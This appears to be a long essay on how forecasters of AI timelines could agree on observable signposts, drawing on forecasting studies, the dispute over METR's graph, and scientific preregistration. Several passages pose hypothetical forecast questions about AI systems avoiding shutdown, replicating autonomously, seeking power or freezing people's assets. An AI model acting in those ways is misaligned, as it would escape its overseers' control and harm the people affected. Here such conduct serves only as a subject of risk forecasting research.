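|---|---|---|---|
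| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1 to 4 together | 9 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 44 |

The three forecasters interpreted the evidence from the first four stages similarly. Cotra, whose timeline was in the middle, would have updated the most. She said her updates were spread fairly evenly because she found the whole scenario plausible and was mostly uncertain about whether each stage would take more computing power or more work than Kokotajlo had allowed.

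Erdil and Kokotajlo differ at stage 4 mostly because they started from different probabilities. Erdil is at 30%. With his own starting 6% and Kokotajlo's ratio of 9, he would be at 36%. With his own ratio of 6.7 and Kokotajlo's starting 50%, he would be at 87%, almost the same as Kokotajlo.

All three forecasters have moved the same way by the end of stage 4, but in percentage points their disagreement has grown, from 44 before the scenario starts to 60. Erdil's central forecast already included considerable progress. He expected AI labs to have revenues of perhaps $30 billion a year within ten years, and he thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five. He also expected the systems to lose coherence over long chains of reasoning, struggle to debug complex code, and have odd gaps in their abilities. He had been struck by reports that GPT-4 couldn't play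 tic-tac-toe. Given that forecast, a popular assistant like the one in stage 2 was only mildly surprising.

Stage 5 closes the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo, because Erdil's credence more than triples while Kokotajlo's barely moves. The ratio of 44 is rough, since ratios are very sensitive to small changes in credence near 100%. If Erdil had said 90%, it would have been 21. Either way, the only event that would bring the two forecasters together is an AI already doing the research at an AI company, about six months before the scenario's superintelligence.

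Kokotajlo asked how far each stage would move a credence but not how likely each stage was, so none of the three stated what they would think if a stage failed to arrive. Their answers still limit how likely they could have thought each stage was. If stage 1 would raise Cotra's credence from 20% to 28%, she can't have thought it more than 71% likely, because 71% of 28% already equals her whole 20%. In general, the chance of reaching a stage can't exceed the credence before it divided by the credence after it. The chance of the first four stages all arriving on schedule is therefore at most 56% for Kokotajlo, 27% for Cotra and 20% for Erdil.

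Erdil's ceiling for stage 5 arriving on time after stage 4 is 32%. If he put the chance at 25%, his forecast would have to fall from 30% to about 8% when stage 5 was missed, losing almost all of its rise since the start. Kokotajlo's ceiling for the same step is 95%, which constrains him very little, since he might have expected AGI by 2027 even if the automation of research came some months late.

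If the three forecasters had also given the probability of each stage, readers could have worked out the missing half of every update and later scored their predictions of the stages. Cotra came closest when she guessed, before seeing the scenario, that she would find it plausible and give it a probability two to five times smaller than Kokotajlo's.

### Doubts about the stages

Before anyone else had answered, Habryka warned that the first few stages were so loosely defined that Erdil would find it hard to give probabilities. Cotra agreed. Erdil gave his numbers "according to my best interpretation" and added afterwards that it would be tricky to decide whether the stages had happened. Kokotajlo accepted the criticism and said he had written the scenario hastily, but still thought it worth comparing with events over the next three years. By early 2026 the participants were unsure whether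 stage 4 had happened.

Stage 4 shows the difficulty because it combines a technical claim (the model learns continually from use), claims about how many people rely on it and about productivity inside the labs, and a rumour about the next model. Any of these could come true without the others, and the scenario has no rule for a stage that only partly arrives. No one gave a number for a stage that arrived a year late, either.

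Stage 5 had the worst ambiguity and the largest update. Cotra was surprised that Erdil went to 95%. She thought that if his timeline had been several decades, it should still take another decade or so to reach AGI after AI began speeding up research. Erdil answered that his number depended on the phrase "basically doing all the work by itself". He had taken it to mean that the AI could do essentially all the work of running an AI lab, and he found it hard to imagine such a system that wasn't already AGI.

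Cotra had read the same words as describing an AI that does the technical research while humans manage it, the way managers at a technology company direct their engineers. Erdil said that on that reading he would be far below 95%, and might update only a little from stage 4, or not at all. His likelihood ratio for stage 5 could be anywhere from 1 to 44, depending on how he read one phrase. At the lower end, he would have stayed near 30% while Kokotajlo went to 95%, and their forecasts would not have converged at any stage of the scenario before AGI itself.

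The two readings reflect a real disagreement about AI. Cotra didn't think it obvious that a system able to do machine-learning research on its own could do everything else, which is consistent with her stopping at 87%. In 2026, Tadepalli made a similar argument against treating the acceleration at Anthropic as a sign that AGI was close. For stage 5 to test Erdil's view, an observer would have needed to specify which jobs at the company the AI could do, and whether people had tried it on the others.

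### A video game and an ML engineer

Before the scenario came up, Cotra had proposed a sharper test. Humans evolved to hunt on the savannah but can also run companies, and she doubted that language models could transfer skills between such different tasks. She asked Erdil to imagine an AI trained to learn unfamiliar video games, on genres including platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. It is then given a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen, and becomes decent after about an hour of play from its own point of view. Asked how seeing this in 2025 would change his timelines, Erdil said he would probably update substantially towards agreeing with her.

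According to Habryka's closing summary, which all three approved, seeing extreme transfer of this kind would also move Cotra to timelines like Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo didn't regard it as a crux, since he expected AI to speed up research without it. If Erdil moved all the way from 6% to Cotra's 20%, the demonstration would have a likelihood ratio of about 4 for him. That is probably an upper limit, since he promised only to move towards her. The ratio would also be 4 for Cotra if she moved from 20% to 50%.

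Stage 3 of the scenario was nearly the same test. In it, a model played "some video games decently on the first try", and Cotra immediately asked how its makers had trained it and how different the new games were from the old ones. Erdil assumed they were mostly similar to games the model had seen, so the stage was worth only a factor of 1.3 to him. If the stage had required an unfamiliar type of game, it might have been worth about three times as much.

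Cotra's test also has a weakness, because neither she nor Erdil expected a large gain in transfer over the next few years, so not seeing one would give them little reason to change their forecasts. Cotra was unsure the gain would come even within a decade, and she thought developers could do without it by training a system directly on the work they wanted done. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which has instincts for catching salmon but would be no use in most other jobs.

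Kokotajlo had also asked Erdil to name a coding task that would significantly shorten his timeline if AI could do it by 2025. The conversation moved on to transfer without an answer, but Kokotajlo reported in a comment under the dialogue that the two had found something similar over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher by training and doesn't write code, though he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. They considered when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would otherwise need, writing and debugging the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within fifteen.

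Kokotajlo proposed that Erdil would update towards him if it happened within four years and that he would update towards Erdil if it didn't, and asked Erdil to confirm the summary. Unlike the scenario, this proposal covers failure as well as success. It also has a deadline, around the end of 2027 if the four years began with the dialogue. Kokotajlo is a natural judge because he would know whether he was getting his experiments done, but he has a stake in the answer, and the phrase "most of these ideas" leaves him some latitude.

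The only thing missing from the agreement is the size of each update. Suppose Kokotajlo gave the event a 60% chance within four years and Erdil gave it 10%. The event would then be six times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's, and its absence 2.25 times as likely on Erdil's. Someone who had trusted the two equally would put 86% on Kokotajlo's view if the event happened within four years, and 69% on Erdil's if it didn't.

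## Why one observation seldom separates short and long timelines

Kokotajlo and Erdil's agreement about the machine-learning engineer was unusual because they expected different results and both were willing to change their forecasts. Most proposed signposts lack one of these conditions, and a little algebra shows why a signpost needs both.

### How far one forecaster expects another to move

Suppose Ada, who has a short timeline, and Ben, who has a long one, disagree about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2039. Ada gives a 60% chance that a particular signpost will be reached by the end of 2027, and Ben gives it 20%. Ben says he would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 at 25% if the signpost is reached and 5% if it is missed.

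Write a and b for the chances that Ada and Ben give the signpost, and h and m for Ben's forecast after a hit and after a miss. Ben's forecast today has to be the average of h and m, using his own chances as weights:

b × h + (1 − b) × m = 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%.

Ada believes what Ben says about his reactions, but she thinks a hit is likelier than he does. Her expectation of his future forecast is

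a × h + (1 − a) × m = 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%.

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives the movement Ada expects from Ben:

(a − b) × (h − m) = 0.4 × 20 points = 8 points.

Ben expects his forecast to stay the same on average, since its possible rise and fall cancel out. Ada expects it to move 8 points towards hers, and both expectations are coherent.

The movement Ada expects in Ben's forecast is the product of how much they disagree about the chance of a hit and how strongly he would react to the result, so it is zero if either factor is zero. If they agreed about the chance of a hit, she would expect him to stay at 9% on average, however strongly he would react. If he would stay at 9% whatever happened, she would expect no movement even if she were certain of a hit and he were certain of a miss. A signpost can divide two people only if they disagree about how likely it is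 and at least one of them would change their forecast in response.

The formula also implies that Ada can't expect Ben's forecast to grow by more than a factor of a/b, which is 3 here. She would expect it to triple, to 27%, only if a miss would take Ben's forecast to zero. If someone starts at 1% and gives a signpost half the chance that Ada does, she can expect their forecast to rise to 2% at most.

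Ben can run the same calculation on Ada. Suppose she is at 50% now and would go to 60% after a hit and 35% after a miss. Ben expects her to move by (0.2 − 0.6) × 25 points, a fall of 10 points to 40%. The gap between them is 41 points today and would be 35 after a hit or 30 after a miss. Most of it remains either way, even though Ada thinks a hit is three times as likely as Ben does and both would revise their forecasts on the result.

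### An experiment in finding cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to look for questions of this kind about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and *Risk Analysis* published an article on the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. The participants disagreed about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

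The organisers recruited 22 people. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. Eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before proposing cruxes. The organisers took 33 questions from about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts, and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants gave the chance of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers used these two numbers and the original forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. They dropped 2% of the answers as logically incoherent.

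The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of those six credited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, which they could have read about without joining the study. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about a third of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in other fields reported updating their beliefs.

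The researchers scored each question with two measures. The value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. If p is her probability of the outcome, q her chance that the event happens, and p₁ and p₀ her probabilities after a yes and a no, then

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty that is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Rises and falls don't cancel in this measure, so it can be well above zero for a forecaster who expects no movement on average. A perfect oracle would be worth H(p), and the researchers usually quote a question's value as a percentage of that maximum. Ben's signpost is worth about 10% of the maximum to him.

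*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a likelihood ratio can't measure how informative a question is expected to be, because it ignores how probable the event is. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%, after two AI-caused disasters of increasing size by 2030. But the median sceptic gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance, so the question had almost no value of information.

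The value of discrimination measures how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Disagreement here means what each would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view if the other is right, added together, which works out as

(difference in probabilities) × (difference in log odds).

The value of discrimination is two people's disagreement today minus the disagreement expected after the answer. Since they may also disagree about how likely a yes is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. The answer should bring them closer if the value is positive and drive them apart if it is negative. On this scale, Ada and Ben's signpost would remove about a third of their disagreement.

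The best question resolving by 2030 removed about 5%. The question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that leading AI models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
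| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would move Yael and Blake further apart. They converge on average only because a no is likelier and would reassure Yael. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points by reducing the original gap by 5.35%. That percentage comes from the log-odds scale, and a weighted average of the two gaps in percentage points gives about 21.7. By the identity above, Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall by 1.8 points, while Yael expects Blake's to rise by 0.004.

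Some questions were likely to widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant who started at 30%, would have moved to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, who started at 0.0000001%, would not have moved either way, and she thought the halving only 1% likely. She should therefore have expected Riley's estimate to rise by about 3.6 percentage points while her own stayed the same.

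This study is a poor guide to disagreements about when AI will arrive, for two reasons. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, so they largely agreed that such AI would arrive this century. The sceptics' probability of extinction also started so close to zero that it could be expected to change very little. Forecasters who disagree about AGI by 2039 often give probabilities of roughly 10% and 50%, and a result in AI research bears more directly on that date than on extinction. Good cruxes should therefore be easier to find for timelines, though the study can't show how much easier. The algebra and the two measures apply unchanged to timelines, as do most of the reasons why the questions were weak.

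### Why the cruxes were weak

Several questions were poor tests of the disagreement because both sides expected much the same thing. Each group gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most careful thinkers would accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. The median concerned participant would have lowered their forecast from 25% to 2% if they had seen such a solution. But because the sceptics thought a solution equally likely, they had no reason to expect the concerned group's forecast to move towards theirs. In an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had also often agreed about the next few years of AI while disagreeing about the end of the century. The sceptics weren't consistently sceptical about AI's abilities. In 2023 they gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems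 by 2030, while the concerned group gave 10%.

Other questions divided the two groups, but learning the answers would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk on either side. One was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, to which the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance and the median sceptic gave 10%. Questions about near-term economic growth would not have changed the median estimates either, partly because growth of 4% a year had happened before without AI.

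Evidence can also come too late. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who thinks in centuries can watch seven years of progress without learning much about the outcome. The sceptics' low starting point made this worse, because someone whose probability is 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about timelines, would have converged only at stage 5 of the six-stage scenario, with little time left to use the answer.

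The two groups also had different cruxes. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether the named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Each group would be moved most if people like themselves changed their minds, presumably because those people would have a good reason. Sceptics also cared about lethal technologies and actual incidents of AI seeking power, while the concerned cared more about progress in alignment research. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that sceptics wait for an event because nothing like this has happened before, whereas anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will come and so pays attention to whatever bears on that theory.

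*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion by applying an algorithm to podcast interviews with leading optimists and pessimists about AI. The algorithm traced most of the disagreement to causal models and forecasts, and less of it to moral differences. That is encouraging, because observations can bear on causal models. But identifying the question behind a disagreement doesn't show that any event expected in the next few years would answer it.

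Vague descriptions weakened other questions. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would come to seek power and self-preservation as means to other goals, yet a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this had no value for the median person in either group. One participant called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because everything depended on what counted and who was judging. Even a fairly precise question could produce unstable answers. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if two AI-caused disasters of increasing size occurred. After about an hour's thought, the figure was 17%, so the same disasters went from raising the estimate of risk to lowering it.

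A vaguely defined event can make two forecasters disagree in advance even if they would agree once it happened, an explanation Rosenberg and colleagues credit to Alex Lawsen. Suppose the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down. Both forecasters would put catastrophe at 30% after an alarming case, such as an AI evading a powerful government, and at 5% after a case that met the wording only on a technicality. If one thinks 80% of the possible yes answers are alarming and the other thinks 10% are, they will forecast 25% and 7.5% conditional on a yes. They will seem to disagree about what the evidence means, but they will agree exactly once they know which kind of case occurred. Splitting the question into the two kinds of case avoids this apparent disagreement, much as a forecaster splits "later or never" into separate rows.

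People may also disagree about which way to update. Some concerned participants would have been more worried if METR found dangerous abilities by 2030, because that would mean AI was advancing quickly. Others would have been less worried, because someone would have caught the problem in time. A question about explosive economic growth by 2070 split opinion in the same way. The median concerned participant gave it a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, yet it would have widened the gap between the median pair.

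The researchers also calculated how much each group should expect the other to learn, by combining one group's probability for an event with the other group's update on it. On these figures, the concerned group expected the median sceptic to learn about 120 times as much from METR's finding as the median sceptic expected to learn, but this was still less than 3% of what someone starting at 0.1% would learn from an oracle. The groups disagreed widely about how likely the finding was, with the sceptics at 1% and the concerned at 25%, but the crux was weak because the sceptics would have moved so little in absolute terms.

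### The dispute over METR's graph

People who disagree about AI timelines most often disagree about what a measurement means, and METR's graph of AI time horizons is the main example. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best benchmark available and relies on the trend in its forecasts. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the design isn't good enough to justify how heavily people rely on it, and has said that the graph shouldn't change anyone's forecast. Marcus and Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the graph is a poor basis for predicting what AI will be able to do.

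The satire *METR Time Horizon 2.0* applied METR's method to Microsoft Excel. On 23 tasks that the writer chose, Excel could handle work that takes an unaided human 6.5 hours, at 80% reliability. That was more than double the score of the best AI model on METR's graph. If a spreadsheet can get a long time horizon, then a long time horizon is fairly probable even if AGI is far away, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

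*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's error bars are too wide. The intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the later model was plainly more capable. This noise weakens the evidence, but it doesn't support long timelines, since it may hide fast progress as easily as slow progress. Thompson notes that Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, has said people are reading too much into METR's graph.

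A reply to Witkin published by Transformer, a publication about AI, accepts that the measure has limits but holds that it contains some signal, so the correct update can't be zero. Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Take the forecaster from the first example, who starts at 20% for AGI by 2039 and thinks a month-long time horizon by the end of 2027 is 60% likely if AGI is coming by then and 20% likely if it is not. Suppose she now gives a probability r that METR's figure tracks the ability that matters, and thinks that otherwise the result is 40% likely whenever AGI arrives. The likelihood ratio becomes

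(0.6r + 0.4(1 − r)) / (0.2r + 0.4(1 − r)).

| Trust in the measure (r) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AGI by 2039 after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 29% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% |

Only someone certain that the graph tracks nothing relevant should leave her forecast unchanged. But a person with 10% trust in the graph moves by less than two points, which is too little to notice. Witkin's position is therefore too strong as a statement about probability, but it could still be nearly right as advice.

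This makes the graph a poor crux. If a believer and a critic both expect METR to report a longer time horizon soon, neither expects the result to change anyone's forecast. If they disagree about whether it will, the critic will still hardly react to the result. Their real disagreement is about r, which suggests looking for signposts that test the measure itself. The reply in Transformer asks critics to write down concrete predictions about how far the results will and won't generalise. For example, a critic might predict that a model with a one-month time horizon will still fail at most month-long projects inside an ordinary company. If the model then completed most of them, the critic would have to raise r and take the later points on the graph more seriously.

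### Would a good question already have done its work?

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a general reason for their modest results. When people disagree a lot, probably no single question would reduce the disagreement much in expectation. If such a question existed, they write, those people "would already disagree less". If this always held, searching for cruxes between short and long timelines would be largely futile.

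An example in the same report shows that two people with coherent forecasts can each expect the other to come round. Alice puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't (about 0.1% for Alice and 0.7% for Bob). Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether this growth happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. On average, Bob expects Alice's forecast to rise to about 40% by 2030, and Alice expects Bob's to fall below 2%.

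We can't use Robert Aumann's agreement theorem to show that Alice and Bob should have settled their disagreement about growth already. Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors must have the same posteriors once those posteriors are common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that many doubt the theorem's relevance to real disputes, largely because real people don't share priors. A simpler problem is that if Aumann's conditions held, Alice and Bob couldn't disagree about extinction either, and we have already granted that they do.

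A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Two people who have been arguing for ten years have already seen the answers to many questions on which they might have made different predictions. Their remaining disagreement is what those answers failed to resolve, so an old, familiar question with an available answer is unlikely to distinguish between their views now. This reasoning applies much less to questions that nobody could have asked until recently, and progress in AI raises such questions quickly.

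The study also fits the argument badly. If big disagreements can't rest on observable questions, the two groups should have given similar probabilities to events before 2030, but they often didn't. On the ten-minute version of the METR question, the median concerned participant gave 40% and the median sceptic gave 1%. The groups' forecasts were not sensitive enough to the answers, and the sceptics' tiny starting probabilities explain much of that. Two people who put AGI by 2039 at 10% and 50% don't start from such small probabilities.

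### Looking for better questions

The 2023 participants may also have asked the wrong questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for plausible events that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each would change their forecasts. Of the 13 questions compared with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, nine scored as more informative than every platform question. The average interview-based question resolving by 2030 was nine times as informative as the average platform question.

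That is a large improvement, but from a low base. The best interview question for 2030 was whether AI systems would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5% of its voters out of a national election. It scored 3.6% of the maximum value of information, while the best platform question scored 0.3%. The study measured how much superforecasters would move, but not whether the questions would bring them closer to people who disagreed with them, so it improved only one factor of the identity. Questions are often popular because the events are important in themselves, so a forecaster who wants a crux for timelines has to ask for one.

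People may be wrong about how far a piece of evidence would move them, so Dai and colleagues measured price changes on a prediction market instead. They gave eight AI models 293 questions from Polymarket and asked each model for a crux, meaning an event due within a 30-day window whose outcome would change the answer. When the event was settled, they compared the original question's average price in the 24 hours before and after. Proposed events that were too vague to settle scored zero. Models with greater general ability found better cruxes, but even the strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Most events that looked relevant beforehand moved prices hardly more than an ordinary day's news did.

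The method would be hard to apply to AGI in 2040, since a price may barely respond to one month's news about a distant event. It also measures how far a whole market moves, so it may miss a crux between two people who move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Still, it tests the claim that a particular event will matter, which forecasters usually make without any test.

In a 2025 podcast conversation, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI, tried to find out why their forecasts differed. Erdil thought US economic growth was more than 30 years from passing 5% a year, while Barnett thought it was 10 to 15 years away. Barnett thought that AI still lacked perhaps only one or two major abilities. Erdil expected new obstacles to appear as old ones fell, and he pointed out that mathematics and coding had benchmarks with clear trends, whereas everyday planning and common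 sense had none. One of his examples of failure was a puzzle in which finding a hidden password pays $3 but opening each of ten files costs $1. The sensible choice is not to play, but the models of the time played anyway. A puzzle like this is easy to score, but a company could train a model to pass it without giving the model common sense, in which case Erdil would learn little from a pass.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 exchange between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, went further into what a shared signpost would need. They were forecasting AI that could maintain and expand itself without any human labour, which requires much more than AGI. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than 10% within twenty, with a median of fifty years. Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate if factories were producing robots with bodies that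 everyone agreed were as good as human ones, and output was doubling every year. She said they differed partly because she counted existing humanoid robots as the start of such a trend and Lee didn't.

Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but said that a robot needing factory repairs every week would still be useless to most buyers. He recalled that Waymo's driverless cars had handled 99% of cases ten years earlier, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Doubling production would therefore change his view only if the robots were also durable. A signpost that specifies output, dexterity and repair costs is better than Cotra's, although it is less likely to be reached soon.

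The interviewer, Clara Collier, then asked what each would expect to observe in the next two or three years if the ten-year forecast was on track. Cotra described two routes. Humanoid robots might improve steadily, or a superintelligent AI might skip them by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. She found it hard to give the second route a very low probability, and Lee disagreed with her about how quickly such an AI could discover radically new technology. Poor robot hands in 2029 would therefore count against only part of her forecast. For Lee, good hands would remove one obstacle but leave others, including the undocumented knowledge of the people who keep chip factories running.

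## What preregistration in science offers

Cotra and Lee each named observations that would matter to them, but they had no standard form for recording their answers and no procedure for handling the arguments that follow a result. Medical researchers have both, as do a growing number of psychologists since about 2011. They need these because a scientist who looks at the data before choosing a hypothesis can usually find one that fits.

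### How registration works

To preregister a study, a researcher files a dated copy of the hypotheses, method and planned analysis with a public registry before she has access to the data. Readers can then compare the final paper with the plan. Under the rules in PsychArchives' *Update your preregistration*, a registry's guide for psychologists, nobody can alter a registered plan. A researcher who changes her mind before seeing the data submits a new dated version, and the old one stays visible. Once she has seen the data, she reports any departure from the plan when she submits the paper.

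A registered report adds a journal's promise to publish the results, however they turn out. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, researchers send the journal their study plan before they collect any data. Reviewers judge whether the question is interesting enough and whether the design can answer it. If they are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing, provided the researchers follow the plan. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, though they may add analyses they thought of later. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

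Preregistration guards against choosing the hypothesis after seeing the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that looked for links between infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits, such as nail-biting. The investigators found several high correlations, but they had tested so many pairs that chance alone would probably have produced some.

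If a planned test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. If a researcher instead runs 20 unrelated tests like this and reports whichever succeeds, the chance of at least one positive when there is no effect anywhere is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, even though the two published papers could look identical.

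A researcher can also keep the hypothesis but switch the outcome, for instance by registering a drug trial to count heart attacks and then reporting cholesterol levels. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite evidence that in about a third of registered clinical trials, the published main outcome differs from the registered one. Registration evidently doesn't prevent switching, but it lets readers catch it. Other trials are never published, though a registry at least shows that they existed. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, against 48% of negative ones.

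### How much difference it makes

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Wiseman and Watt summarise several similar comparisons and add their own from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers.

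| Registered studies | Comparison group | Positive if registered | Positive if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology registered reports, first hypothesis | Ordinary papers | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, including registered reports, first hypothesis | Random sample of papers | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, including registered reports, all formal tests | Papers in the same journal issues | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, registry only, all formal tests | Related papers | about 68% | about 68% |
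| Parapsychology registered reports, 1976–1992 | Other reports | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Parapsychology, reviewed registry, 2012–2025 | Papers in the same journals | 16% | 46.6% |

The fourth row matters most to forecasters. Those researchers filed their plans on a registry where hardly anyone checked them, and they reported positive results as often as everyone else. The parapsychology registry at Edinburgh University is also only a registry, but its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study, and they sent almost every submission back for revision. Researchers can't withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries work only with a good deal of scrutiny. Watt helped found the registry, and the comparison rests on only a few data sets, but the explanation is plausible because a vague plan rules out very little.

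None of these researchers randomly assigned studies to be registered. Scientists who register may be more careful, or may save the format for riskier hypotheses, and either habit would lower the share of positive results even if registration had no effect. At Edinburgh, 15 of the 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results when Wiseman and Watt counted. There is some evidence, however, that registered reports are better papers. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes a study in which researchers who didn't know the format of the papers rated registered reports as good as or better than ordinary ones on all 19 quality criteria.

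### What registration can't do

Registering a plan in advance doesn't fix a bad theory or a flawed experiment. If psychic powers don't exist, a test with a 5% false-positive rate should succeed about 5% of the time, so a 16% success rate is still suspiciously high. Wiseman and Watt point out that registered experiments can suffer from poor randomisation or let information reach the subject through the ordinary senses, and a plan may describe such an experiment exactly. Registration also doesn't show that the prediction follows from the theory, so researchers still have to argue for that.

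Gelman (2024) argues in *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling* that a plan lists what a researcher will do and doesn't forbid her to do more. This is a reply to another criticism of preregistration, that a fixed plan stifles discovery and that Alexander Fleming would have missed penicillin if he had preregistered his study. Fleming could have carried out his protocol and gone on looking at the mould.

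Rubin (2025) makes a more technical objection in *Preregistration, Severity, & Deviations*, arguing that registration doesn't make the severity of a test easier to judge if researchers may depart from their plans. A test of a claim is severe if the claim, were it false, would probably fail. Willroth and Atherton (2024) report in *Best Laid Plans* that researchers rarely follow a plan perfectly and that most departures in psychology go unreported. Rubin is answering Daniël Lakens and colleagues, who have argued that registration helps other scientists judge severity. Defenders used to say instead that registration separates confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones, but neither statisticians nor philosophers have an agreed formal definition of the difference.

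Both sides accept that some departures are sensible. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) lists five reasons for one: an unforeseen event, an error in the plan, missing information, the failure of an untested assumption, and the discovery that a supporting hypothesis is false. A departure can make a test more or less severe. If the planned analysis assumes that measurements are independent and they turn out not to be, sticking to the plan would give a worse test. Lakens therefore asks researchers to report each departure and assess its effect on the test. Most departures go unreported, and Rubin's objection is still strong against those, but readers can at least dispute the ones that researchers report.

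### Does it matter who spoke first?

Preregistration is based on the assumption that a prediction made in advance counts for more than an explanation found afterwards. Philosophers have disputed this since the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were fit to "impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason provides the extra support.

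Bayes' rule seems to favour Mill and Keynes, because the likelihood ratio P(E | A) / P(E | not A) does not depend on when someone thought of A. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, sees a tension between popular calls for preregistration and any method that measures evidence this way. In Mayo's view, a hypothesis formed after seeing the data is suspect only when the search made it easy to find one that fit. A detective who finds a suspect by searching a DNA database has built the hypothesis from the data, but the match is still strong evidence, because an innocent person would almost never match.

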